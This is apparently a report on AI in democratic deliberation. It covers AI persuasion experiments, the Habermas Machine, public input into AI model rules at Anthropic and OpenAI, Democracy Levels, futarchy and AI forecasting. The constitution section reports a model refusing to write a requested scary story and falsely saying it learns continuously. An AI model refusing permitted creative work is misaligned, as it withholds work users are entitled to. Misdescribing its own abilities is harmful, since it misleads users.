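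A mediator that argues well could change participants' views as well as record their agreement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to change strangers' minds, in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Christopher Summerfield, who helped lead the work on the Habermas Machine, supervised the study.

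In the experiments on British policy questions, people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral, ordinary members of the public shifted the opinions of the people they talked to by 4.7 points, and elite competitive debaters shifted them by 8.3. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

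The AI's advantage appears to come from how much information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to about the length and speed of a debater's, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Accuracy mattered less, since false claims were about as persuasive as true ones and people could hardly tell which conversations contained more of them.

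By September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effects on donations had also disappeared. The participants had volunteered for paid online studies and talked to strangers, so the results may differ in face-to-face meetings or between people who know each other.

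The Habermas Machine is less suited to this kind of persuasion because it does not converse with anyone, its statements are short, and its designers trained it to win approval from the whole group. They found no significant relationship between the positions its drafts favoured and the direction in which groups moved. This offers some reassurance about accidental bias in that system, but it does not rule out an operator deliberately instructing a newer model to favour one side.

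Tessler and colleagues suggest adding features that would increase this risk, such as an AI that informs participants or coaches them one-to-one before the group meets, though they acknowledge the danger of manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect fades, but this would offer little protection if the group voted the same afternoon, when the effect was still at full strength. A public body might adopt the resulting policy long before opinions drifted back.

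A mediator can also steer a group without changing anyone's mind, because people can rank only the statements it drafts. In the example about computing power, if the model never drafted a statement proposing a one-year cap, the group could choose only between a permanent cap and none. An organiser could let participants add their own statements to the ballot, or give the same opinions to a model from another company and compare the drafts. At least one of these precautions would be essential if an AI company supplied the mediator for a discussion about regulating AI companies.

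### Does automation weaken people's ability to deliberate?

DemocracyNext, a research and action institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, objects to some uses of AI even when the resulting statement is good. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, argue that an assembly also trains its members. They list seven "deliberative muscles": self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. People keep these abilities by using them, so a tool that does the work for citizens may leave them less able to do it themselves.

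Chwalisz and colleagues sort good uses from bad ones with a distinction borrowed from the scientist David Krakauer. A complementary tool leaves people with a skill after they stop using it, as practice with an abacus improves mental arithmetic, while a competitive tool causes the skill to decline. They regard translation and transcription as nearly harmless. They think a first-draft summary has some downside but may be worthwhile if the group then revises it. They count systems that generate a consensus without people meeting as competitive, because members no longer have to sit with someone who disagrees and reckon with that person's experience. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* makes the related argument that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

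The objection applies only partly to the Habermas Machine. Participants practise reasoning and self-reflection when they put their own views into words, judge several statements and explain what is wrong with one, but they don't practise listening to another person, handling conflict or writing a compromise together. Participants do even less in Habermolt. Chwalisz and colleagues say that people exercise none of the seven abilities when AI agents deliberate in their place. Few Habermolt users ever corrected their agents, which is consistent with that concern.

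It is unclear whether people actually lose skills. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tools are untested and that their own analysis often has to rely on general principles. In surveys after the Habermas Machine experiments, participants frequently reported learning about the issue and other views. That is encouraging, but people can feel they have learned something without becoming better at deliberating.

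The system's designers, Tessler and colleagues, concede that private mediation loses much of the trust and empathy that can grow when people meet, and they leave open whether an agreement needs these to last. They reply that the system's drafts are only proposals, which people can criticise or reject, and that a human facilitator could edit a draft before showing it to the group. They also point to the people who never get a seat in a face-to-face assembly. For most people, the realistic alternative to an AI mediator is an opinion poll or no consultation, and writing and defending an opinion gives them more practice than either. This argument is weaker if a government uses the cheaper tool to replace an assembly it would otherwise have held.

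AI might also teach some of these skills. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, built a tool in which people draft a policy and a language model predicts how 90 real interviewees would respond. In a randomised study of 44 students, one group could play recordings of the interviewees explaining their views, while the other saw only the predicted levels of support. The group with recordings reported understanding other perspectives better, and their policies acknowledged more of those perspectives. The team includes Michiel Bakker, who co-led the work on the Habermas Machine, and Eugene Yi, a co-author of DemocracyNext's paper.

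The study was small, and both groups used AI, so it does not show that the tool works better than an ordinary discussion. Ravi and colleagues also measured the students' work while they had the tool and their impressions soon afterwards. To apply Krakauer's distinction, researchers would need to test people after they have stopped using it. Trials with local councils, such as the think tank Demos's trial in the London borough of Camden, could provide that test if they compared residents who deliberated with and without AI. Some months later, both groups would discuss a new question without AI, and observers who did not know which group was which would judge how well they listened, gave reasons and dealt with disagreement.

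## Public input into the rules AI models follow

AI companies write rules for how their models should behave, such as when to refuse a request and how to answer a political question. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether members of the public could write such rules instead. For the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected proposals and votes from about a thousand Americans and trained a language model on the result. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) published the votes, the method, the public's rules and Anthropic's own rules in *Collective Constitutional AI*, so outsiders can follow nearly every step from a vote to a trained model.

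### From 1,127 suggestions to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not let Huang and colleagues match participants on race. They required participants to have read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month, because pilots without this filter had attracted too many junk answers. They did not expect the filter to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT never discuss it, so the sample probably left out people who were affected by AI but not interested in it.

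Participants voted on possible rules in a modified version of Polis and could propose their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant. Staff at the two organisations then turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They made several decisions in this process without participants' input.

Before voting opened, staff wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation. However, nine of the 21 reappear in the final constitution, either almost word for word or merged with similar suggestions. Five of those nine were based on Anthropic's principles, which explains part of the agreement between the public and the company.

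Moderators removed about three quarters of what participants submitted, including duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they judged irrelevant. One statement they judged irrelevant proposed that AI should report illegal activity. They removed it because changing a chatbot's constitution would not enable it to report a crime, but this meant that the preference did not appear in the result.

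Staff chose among the remaining statements using Polis's consensus score, the product of the agreement rates in the two opinion groups the software had found. One group was nearly twice the size of the other. Staff kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, because they thought the training method was more likely to work on a list of similar length. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement could reach it with about 85% agreement in both groups, or with 95% in one and just over 76% in the other. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off.

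Three people then combined statements that expressed the same idea, and staff reworded the results as instructions for choosing between responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The constitution had 75 principles. Merging kept popular ideas from counting several times, but it also discarded evidence of what mattered most to people. Ten statements about bias and objectivity became four principles, each with the same weight as the principle of choosing the "least scary" response.

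### Where the public and the company differed

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared roughly half of their concepts. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. It had no close equivalent of Anthropic's principles on medical advice or on answers suitable for children.

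Anthropic's constitution also had four principles about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. One of the seed statements was about respecting non-Western perspectives, but the public constitution contains no such principle. This is a weakness if people around the world use the model, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an American sample cannot represent them.

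The consensus score also filtered out statements about some of the hardest choices. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the two opinion groups to enter the constitution. Huang and colleagues did not ask participants how to weigh one principle against another, and left such conflicts to the model.

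*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but cautions that it involves a kind of majority rule. Polis's score limits this, but does little to protect a minority whose members are spread across both opinion groups. If a tenth of each group objects to a principle and everyone else agrees, the principle still scores 0.81 and passes.

### Two models, two constitutions

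Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, replaces some human ratings with an AI judge. A model produces pairs of responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The judge picks the response that better fits a principle from the constitution, and training makes responses like it more likely. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the human feedback used to train both models to be helpful.

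The public's rules did not make the model less capable. The model answered 72.3% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% on a school mathematics test, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the other model. It also showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility, although researchers have criticised tests of this kind for missing the harms they are meant to measure.

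Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harm, Anthropic's version scored 22 points and the public's scored 0, a gap equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. This result is harder to interpret because the paper calls the measure harmlessness in the text, which would favour Anthropic's version, but harmfulness in the table. Either way, the difference is small and only just statistically significant.

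The researchers also compared the models' answers with American opinion surveys. The model with the public's rules matched people's political opinions less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more questions that called for an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality.

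Some sample answers show that a model's behaviour can differ from what a principle was meant to produce. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model with Anthropic's constitution wrote one, but the model with the public's constitution refused. The researchers link the refusal to the "least scary" principle, though participants who supported it may have been thinking of threats rather than horror stories. Another principle favoured responses that show learning from mistakes. When a user asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model said it was designed to learn continuously, while Anthropic's said, more accurately, that its training had fixed its knowledge. The public's model did better when asked whether the moon landing was faked, explaining the evidence that the landings happened, while Anthropic's declined to take a view.

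The researchers wrote prompts to bring out such differences, so the examples do not show how common the differences are. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on designing constitutions, still said that nobody had investigated adherence to specific principles. Collective Constitutional AI is therefore fairly well understood up to the written constitution, which anyone can compare with the votes, but much less is known about how the constitution affects the model.

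### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI first funded outside experiments through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which began in May 2023 and gave grants to teams including vTaiwan's. According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, the company then formed a Collective Alignment team to build a system for bringing public input into its products. In February 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, the pilots were not representative but had already influenced some changes to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

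OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Participants ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts and explained their choices. This avoids some of the vagueness of voting on general principles, as in Anthropic's experiment, because the rankings show what people want in a specific case, such as a request for a horror story.

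OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so it may have ranked popular responses higher where the Spec was unclear. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

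A researcher and a reasoning model separately looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce these disagreements. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated process missed. In an internal review, staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and product plans. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants.

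According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. OpenAI uses "clarification" to mean a change that already fits the Spec's principles. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content more closely, but the company refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product development. On this account, both of these requests went beyond OpenAI's existing policy.

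A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a rule that suits the crowd can be a poor guide to what a particular person wants. It released about 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated, covering 986 prompts. Some criteria pulled in different directions: for a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one called for no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another called for relevant Islamic context. In a test on new responses, scores based on the criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three quarters of comparisons, but matched an individual's preference only a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

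Meta's Community Forums, developed with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, add discussion, which Huang and colleagues list as a possible improvement to their own method. Rose, who worked at Meta at the time, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that the programme has grown into a cross-industry effort to ask people around the world how companies should design AI. Rose supports such exercises but says that people saw many early attempts at public input on AI as "nice to have", which made them easy to keep separate from core governance.

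### The rule documents of 2026

Public input had some influence on OpenAI's rules by 2026, but its influence on Anthropic's is hard to find. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), public feedback has led to many changes since the first version in 2024. The company lists feedback forms, public criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input as sources. It does not say how many changes came from each, so outsiders cannot tell how much the democratic input contributed. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

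The instructions for Anthropic's 2023 public vote told participants that the researchers would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". Anthropic trained a research model on the full public constitution that resulted. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company also used one clause from that constitution to train a model that it released.

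In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that the 2023 constitution was a list of principles, while the new one is a detailed document meant to help models apply broad principles with good judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic staff and several Claude models as authors and thanks external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen named outside contributors, two of them Catholic clergy. Consulting experts is very different from holding a public vote, and any influence from the 2023 participants would be indirect. Anthropic says publishing the text lets people give useful feedback, but this gives them no formal power over it.

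The new format would also make the 2023 method harder to repeat, because Polis ranks short statements and can't show whether people accept an argument many pages long. A company could instead give a representative group a draft, with examples of how the model would behave under it, and ask them to propose amendments.

### Grading the exercises by how much power they transferred

Ovadya and colleagues propose Democracy Levels, a framework that grades how much power over one area of decisions an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They modelled it partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

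| Level | What the democratic process does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone | Claude's 2026 constitution, if expert review was the only outside input |
| L1 | Informs the organisation, which decides when to ask and how to use the answer | Collective Constitutional AI; OpenAI's 2025 study; Meta's Community Forums |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria set in advance | None of these exercises |
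| L3 | Makes a decision that binds the organisation, as long as it is feasible | None of these exercises |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when agreed conditions arise | Meta's Oversight Board, for individual posts |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes, within a system of checks and balances | None of these exercises |

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at L1 and say that Anthropic's experiment is arguably there too. Two of them worked at Meta, though L1 is not a favourable rating for the company. By their definitions, OpenAI's 2025 study is also at L1, because participants ranked responses and OpenAI decided what to do with the rankings. The earlier grants programme reached L1 at most.

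The Oversight Board has a high level because its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, although its broader policy advice is only L1. But the board was not designed to represent the public, so a high level alone does not make a process democratic. The framework therefore also covers quality, including whether participants are representative, well informed and able to deliberate. Anthropic's experiment does well on transparency but poorly on deliberation, because participants voted on short statements without discussing them. OpenAI's study gave people concrete cases, but they judged each one separately, and the automated analysis is harder for outsiders to inspect.

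According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic could have reached L2 by fixing in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's statements. It could have reached L3 with a binding promise to adopt the result. But they warn against binding an organisation to a badly made decision. The refusal to write a scary story is a mild example of what could happen if a company had to apply every popular principle without testing it first.

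### Can a company ignore the answer?

A company can run a consultation mainly for publicity if it chooses the question, the participants and how the answers are used, and L1 does not prevent this. Anthropic's staff set the cut-off and the wording, and OpenAI's reviewers rejected a popular request they considered risky. Participants had no way to appeal these decisions.

OpenAI had a serious reason to refuse tailored political content. Someone who ranks four answers to a single prompt cannot see what would happen if millions of people received messages designed to persuade each of them individually. But this is also a reason to explain the risk to participants and ask them again. If most still wanted tailored political content, OpenAI would have had to justify its refusal to an informed public.

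Defenders of these exercises can reply that no company could be expected to give up any power until someone had shown that the idea was feasible. Huang and colleagues showed this for training, as ordinary people produced a usable set of rules and the model's capabilities held up. There was also little polarisation. For the median statement, the shares of agree and disagree votes differed by 75 percentage points, although vague wording makes agreement easier.

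This is a good defence of the 2023 experiment, but it is less convincing three years later. Companies have shown that they can collect public views and train models on them, but not that they will accept a rule they dislike. A small trial could test this too. A company could choose one low-risk question, such as how readily its model should write horror stories, publish its grounds for a veto before the vote, and adopt the result for a year. That would meet the definition of L2 and show whether the company kept its promise.

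Some critics would rather leave such decisions to governments. Ovadya and colleagues answer that regulation is crucial but insufficient, because companies know more about their systems and can act faster, and because AI's effects cross borders. These are reasons for companies, as well as governments, to consult the public. But a company could still drop the process once it becomes inconvenient, and preventing that would take a legal commitment or outside pressure.

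### Rules for behaviour and decisions about pace

The published questions from Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover whether to build stronger AI systems or how fast. Anthropic's participants answered the question "What rules should our AI follow?" Someone who thought the company should not build the AI at all could hardly express that view as a rule for choosing between two responses. Huang and colleagues say they did not address organisational or governance decisions, and worry that their work could distract from those decisions. OpenAI's prompts were based on sections of the Model Spec that also concern behaviour, such as fairness, empathy and how to express uncertainty. Rose describes the programme that Meta began as being about how companies should design AI, which suggests a similar focus.

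A grade on the Democracy Levels applies only to the decisions a process covers. A company could give the public a binding vote on how its chatbot talks about politics and still decide alone when to train a more powerful model. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for a democratic process is stronger when a decision greatly affects outsiders who cannot easily opt out. One of their examples is deciding what safety thresholds increasingly capable models must meet before release.

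## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets as guides to AI policy

Anyone deciding when to train a more powerful AI model has to estimate what would happen if developers went ahead and if they waited. Experts often disagree about such estimates. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts fundamentally disagreed about where the cold war was heading (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock began collecting forecasts that he could check later. Forecasting platforms now do this on a large scale by publishing questions, gathering probabilities and scoring them once the answers are known. On prediction markets, people bet on the answers.

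### Scores, averages and prices

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which G. W. Brier proposed in 1950 in a journal for weather forecasters. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one person gives an 80% chance that an AI company will report a serious accident this year and another gives 55%, they score 0.04 and about 0.20 if a company reports one, and 0.64 and about 0.30 if none does.

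| Forecast | Score if there is an accident | Score if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Average of the two, 67.5% | 0.11 | 0.46 |

The bolder forecaster does much better if the accident happens and much worse if it doesn't. But exaggerating worsens a forecaster's score on average. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by claiming 90%. Always answering 50% also scores 0.25, so a forecaster has to beat that figure over many questions to show any skill.

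The simplest way to pool forecasts is to average them. The pooled forecast never scores worse than the average score of the individual forecasts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Expert panels often report the median instead, so that one extreme answer has little effect.

A market pools forecasts without anyone having to combine them, as *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) explains. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a particular accident happens and sells for 30 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Trading continues until nobody sees a bargain worth the risk. If the price settles at 38 cents, the traders' combined estimate is roughly 38%.

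The economist Robin Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007) collects evidence that prediction market prices are accurate. Betting markets beat major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, and markets beat Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. But Hanson found no study that compared markets directly with academic institutions, and expert reports are the usual alternative to markets for a government considering AI policy.

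### Futarchy

Hanson proposes a system of government he calls futarchy, in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and traders would bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law if market prices clearly indicated that it would increase expected welfare.

In *Futarchy*, Hanson suggests that the measure could start with national income and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. For AI policy, much of the dispute would be over the measure itself. Faster AI research might raise income every year until a catastrophe, so before anyone could trade, representatives would have to decide how much growth to give up for lower risk.

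The market estimates a policy's effect by comparing the prices of two sets of bets on the same outcome. Bettors in the first set get their money back if the policy fails, and those in the second get it back if the policy passes. Each price is therefore a conditional forecast, an estimate of how likely the outcome is if the policy is adopted (for the first set) or rejected (for the second).

Hanson describes futarchy as an untried form of government. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, an essay critical of the idea, says futarchy has seen little practical use.

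### How a helpful treaty can look harmful

Conditional forecasts can be perfectly accurate and still point to the wrong policy. Suppose governments are considering a treaty to slow AI training. There is a 20% chance of a scare, such as an AI system nearly causing a disaster. The treaty passes 80% of the time after a scare and 10% of the time otherwise. Without a treaty, the risk of a catastrophe is 20% after a scare and 4% if there was none. A treaty, if its members can verify that everyone complies, halves the risk in both cases. Out of 10,000 possible futures, this gives:

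| | Number of futures | Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scare, treaty | 1,600 | 10% | 160 |
| Scare, no treaty | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| No scare, treaty | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| No scare, no treaty | 7,200 | 4% | 288 |

Catastrophe occurs in 176 of the 2,400 futures with a treaty (about 7.3%) and in 368 of the 7,600 without one (about 4.8%). A market that priced both risks correctly would therefore make the treaty seem harmful. Yet the risk would be 3.6% if governments always adopted the treaty and 7.2% if they never did.

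The forecasts are misleading because governments mostly sign the treaty when things already look dangerous. About two thirds of the futures with a treaty follow a scare, compared with about one in twenty of the futures without one. So a trader who learns that the treaty passed mainly learns that there was probably a scare.

The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, found a similar difficulty in an existing play-money market. Its prices implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. A no-fly zone might well have caused escalation, but declaring one would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were willing to take risks, and they might then have taken other risks.

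Promising to follow the market does not remove the problem. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a later post by Dynomight, illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organiser flips the coin whose contracts cost more and refunds everyone who bet on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a sensible trader pays more for coin B, because the trader will probably be paid if B always lands heads and will get a refund if someone discovers that it always lands tails and its price collapses.

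Bolton Bailey tested this with real traders and revealed coin B's true nature 24 hours before the market closed. They bid far more for coin B at first, but the prices were right by the end.

### Repairs

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that these prices are biased but thinks organisers can avoid the problem. The bias arises when new information comes out after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision, so he would leave no time for that to happen. If trading on the treaty started only after everyone knew whether there had been a scare, the treaty would look helpful in either case. After a scare, the prices would be 10% with a treaty and 20% without one. If there was no scare, they would be 2% and 4%.

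Hanson also proposes announcing the time of the decision shortly beforehand and letting people with inside knowledge trade. This suits a company board better than a treaty, because negotiations can last for years and governments may receive secret intelligence about AI systems until the day they sign.

Another remedy is to make some decisions at random, as in a medical trial. In Dynomight's version, the decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. On a 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the decision maker can use the market's advice. On a 20, a coin flip decides and the bets stand. The result of the coin flip doesn't depend on whether there has been a scare, so the prices reflect the effect of the policy itself. But few governments would let a coin flip decide on a treaty, and Dynomight hopes NATO never decides on a no-fly zone this way.

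Making the lottery rarer doesn't remove the cost. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, explain that every option, even one that looks bad, must keep some chance of being chosen. The smaller that chance, the larger the payouts must be if the option is chosen, so the organiser could face enormous losses.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a less disruptive lottery that would cancel about 5% of the changes a market had approved but never force through a change that nobody wanted. In the example, it would cancel one in twenty treaties that were about to pass. The risk would be 14.7% in those cases and 7.3% where the treaty went ahead, which correctly shows that the treaty halves the risk.

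However, as a reader of Hanson's post suggested, this seems to require separate bets on the randomly cancelled cases. If those cases were pooled with all other futures without a treaty, they would raise the no-treaty forecast only from 4.8% to 5.0%. But separate bets would almost always be refunded, because the lottery would cancel a treaty in only about 1.2% of futures.

Wang and Pfeiffer avoid the lottery by scoring forecasters on how well they predict a piece of evidence that the decision maker holds privately, such as the result of a confidential safety test, instead of the final outcome. Forecasters' rewards then don't depend on which policy is chosen, so the decision maker can always choose the option that looks best. The method works only if the evidence is a good guide to the outcome. Wang and Pfeiffer tested it in simulations with two options, which are much simpler than a decision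 about an AI treaty.

### Thin markets, manipulation and insiders

A market also needs enough traders. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), prediction markets grew from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry in 2026. But money bet on popular questions does little to improve the accuracy of others. Conditional markets are especially unattractive to traders because their money may be tied up for months and then refunded without a profit. In the treaty example, bets conditional on the treaty passing would be refunded 76% of the time.

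Hanson argues that small markets can work, citing laboratory experiments in which four traders with $4 each pooled information well. But some recent profits suggest that prices on large platforms can be quite wrong. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck may have contributed, but such gains are hard to make if prices are accurate. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, made a more ordinary 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September.

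In an ordinary market, traders can profit at a manipulator's expense by correcting the price. This defence is weaker in a conditional market. Suppose a company that opposes the treaty buys contracts that pay out if there is a catastrophe after the treaty passes. The price rises, the treaty looks dangerous, and governments reject it. The market then refunds all bets that were conditional on the treaty passing, so the company loses nothing and the traders who bet against it gain nothing. A commenter on *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* made this point about rich manipulators in general. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways to rig such markets in cryptocurrency projects and concludes that human reviewers are still needed.

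People can also change the outcome of a bet. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reciting words that people had bet would come up during it. The stakes were small, but an AI company could delay a release or publish a test result to settle a bet.

Whether to let insiders trade is a harder choice. In January 2026 an account on the prediction market Polymarket made more than $400,000 from bets on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, placed shortly before American forces captured him. Trades like these make a price more accurate, but they can also expose a secret operation and drive away traders who are tired of losing to better-informed ones. Hanson wants officials to trade because it would reduce the bias in conditional prices. But an official with money on the treaty would have a personal reason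 to pass or block it. A platform could instead publish what officials know before trading begins, though governments would probably refuse to reveal intelligence.

### Expert forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026. One question was about a benchmark from the organisation METR that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. When the survey began, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the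 survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

An earlier survey's forecasts were further off. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five.

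The pattern goes back to a 2022 tournament that included questions about three AI benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had assigned probabilities of 21% to 44% to the results that later occurred, and superforecasters only 7% to 20%. On a yes-or-no question about an event that happened, the lowest of these forecasts, 7.2%, would have had a Brier score of 0.86, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

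However, forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two others, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which tests cybersecurity skills. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. A government could reasonably assume that the technology may arrive sooner than the median forecast, but not that every forecast about AI is too cautious.

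### AI forecasters

AI systems became strong forecasters in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Harford reports a score of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people (higher is better). On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

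Most of these systems combine a general language model with a "scaffold", a program that guides it through research, gives it tools and collects several estimates. Wilson (2026), in *Spring 2026 FutureEval Analysis*, found that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems in a separate Metaculus tournament, although the gap had nearly closed. The writer de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, changed his mind within a year about whether AI could compete with the best human forecasters. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the answer.

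Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has the opposite interest. It objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that the questions resolved so far are mostly the shortest-term ones and often come from regularly updated databases. Predicting next month's commodity price is rather different from predicting how China would respond to an American cap on AI training.

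Policy advice also requires conditional forecasts. An AI system can make them without traders or refunds, but it may be worse at them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for the article thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected it to improve gradually. Even a perfect conditional forecast of the treaty would give the misleading figures of 7.3% and 4.8%, so the user would have to ask what the treaty would cause.

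### Questions that nobody can score in time

A good record on short questions is useful because it gives forecasters feedback and shows users whom to trust, but many of the most important questions about AI provide neither. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defined this as a system that outperforms top professionals on nearly all economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Governments will have to act before anyone can calculate Brier scores for these forecasts.

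Forecasts of this kind can also change greatly before the outcome is known. On Metaculus, the median date for a "weakly general" AI system moved from the early 2040s to the late 2020s during 2022, as more capable models appeared. The new date may be better than the old one, but such a fast change suggests that neither deserved much confidence.

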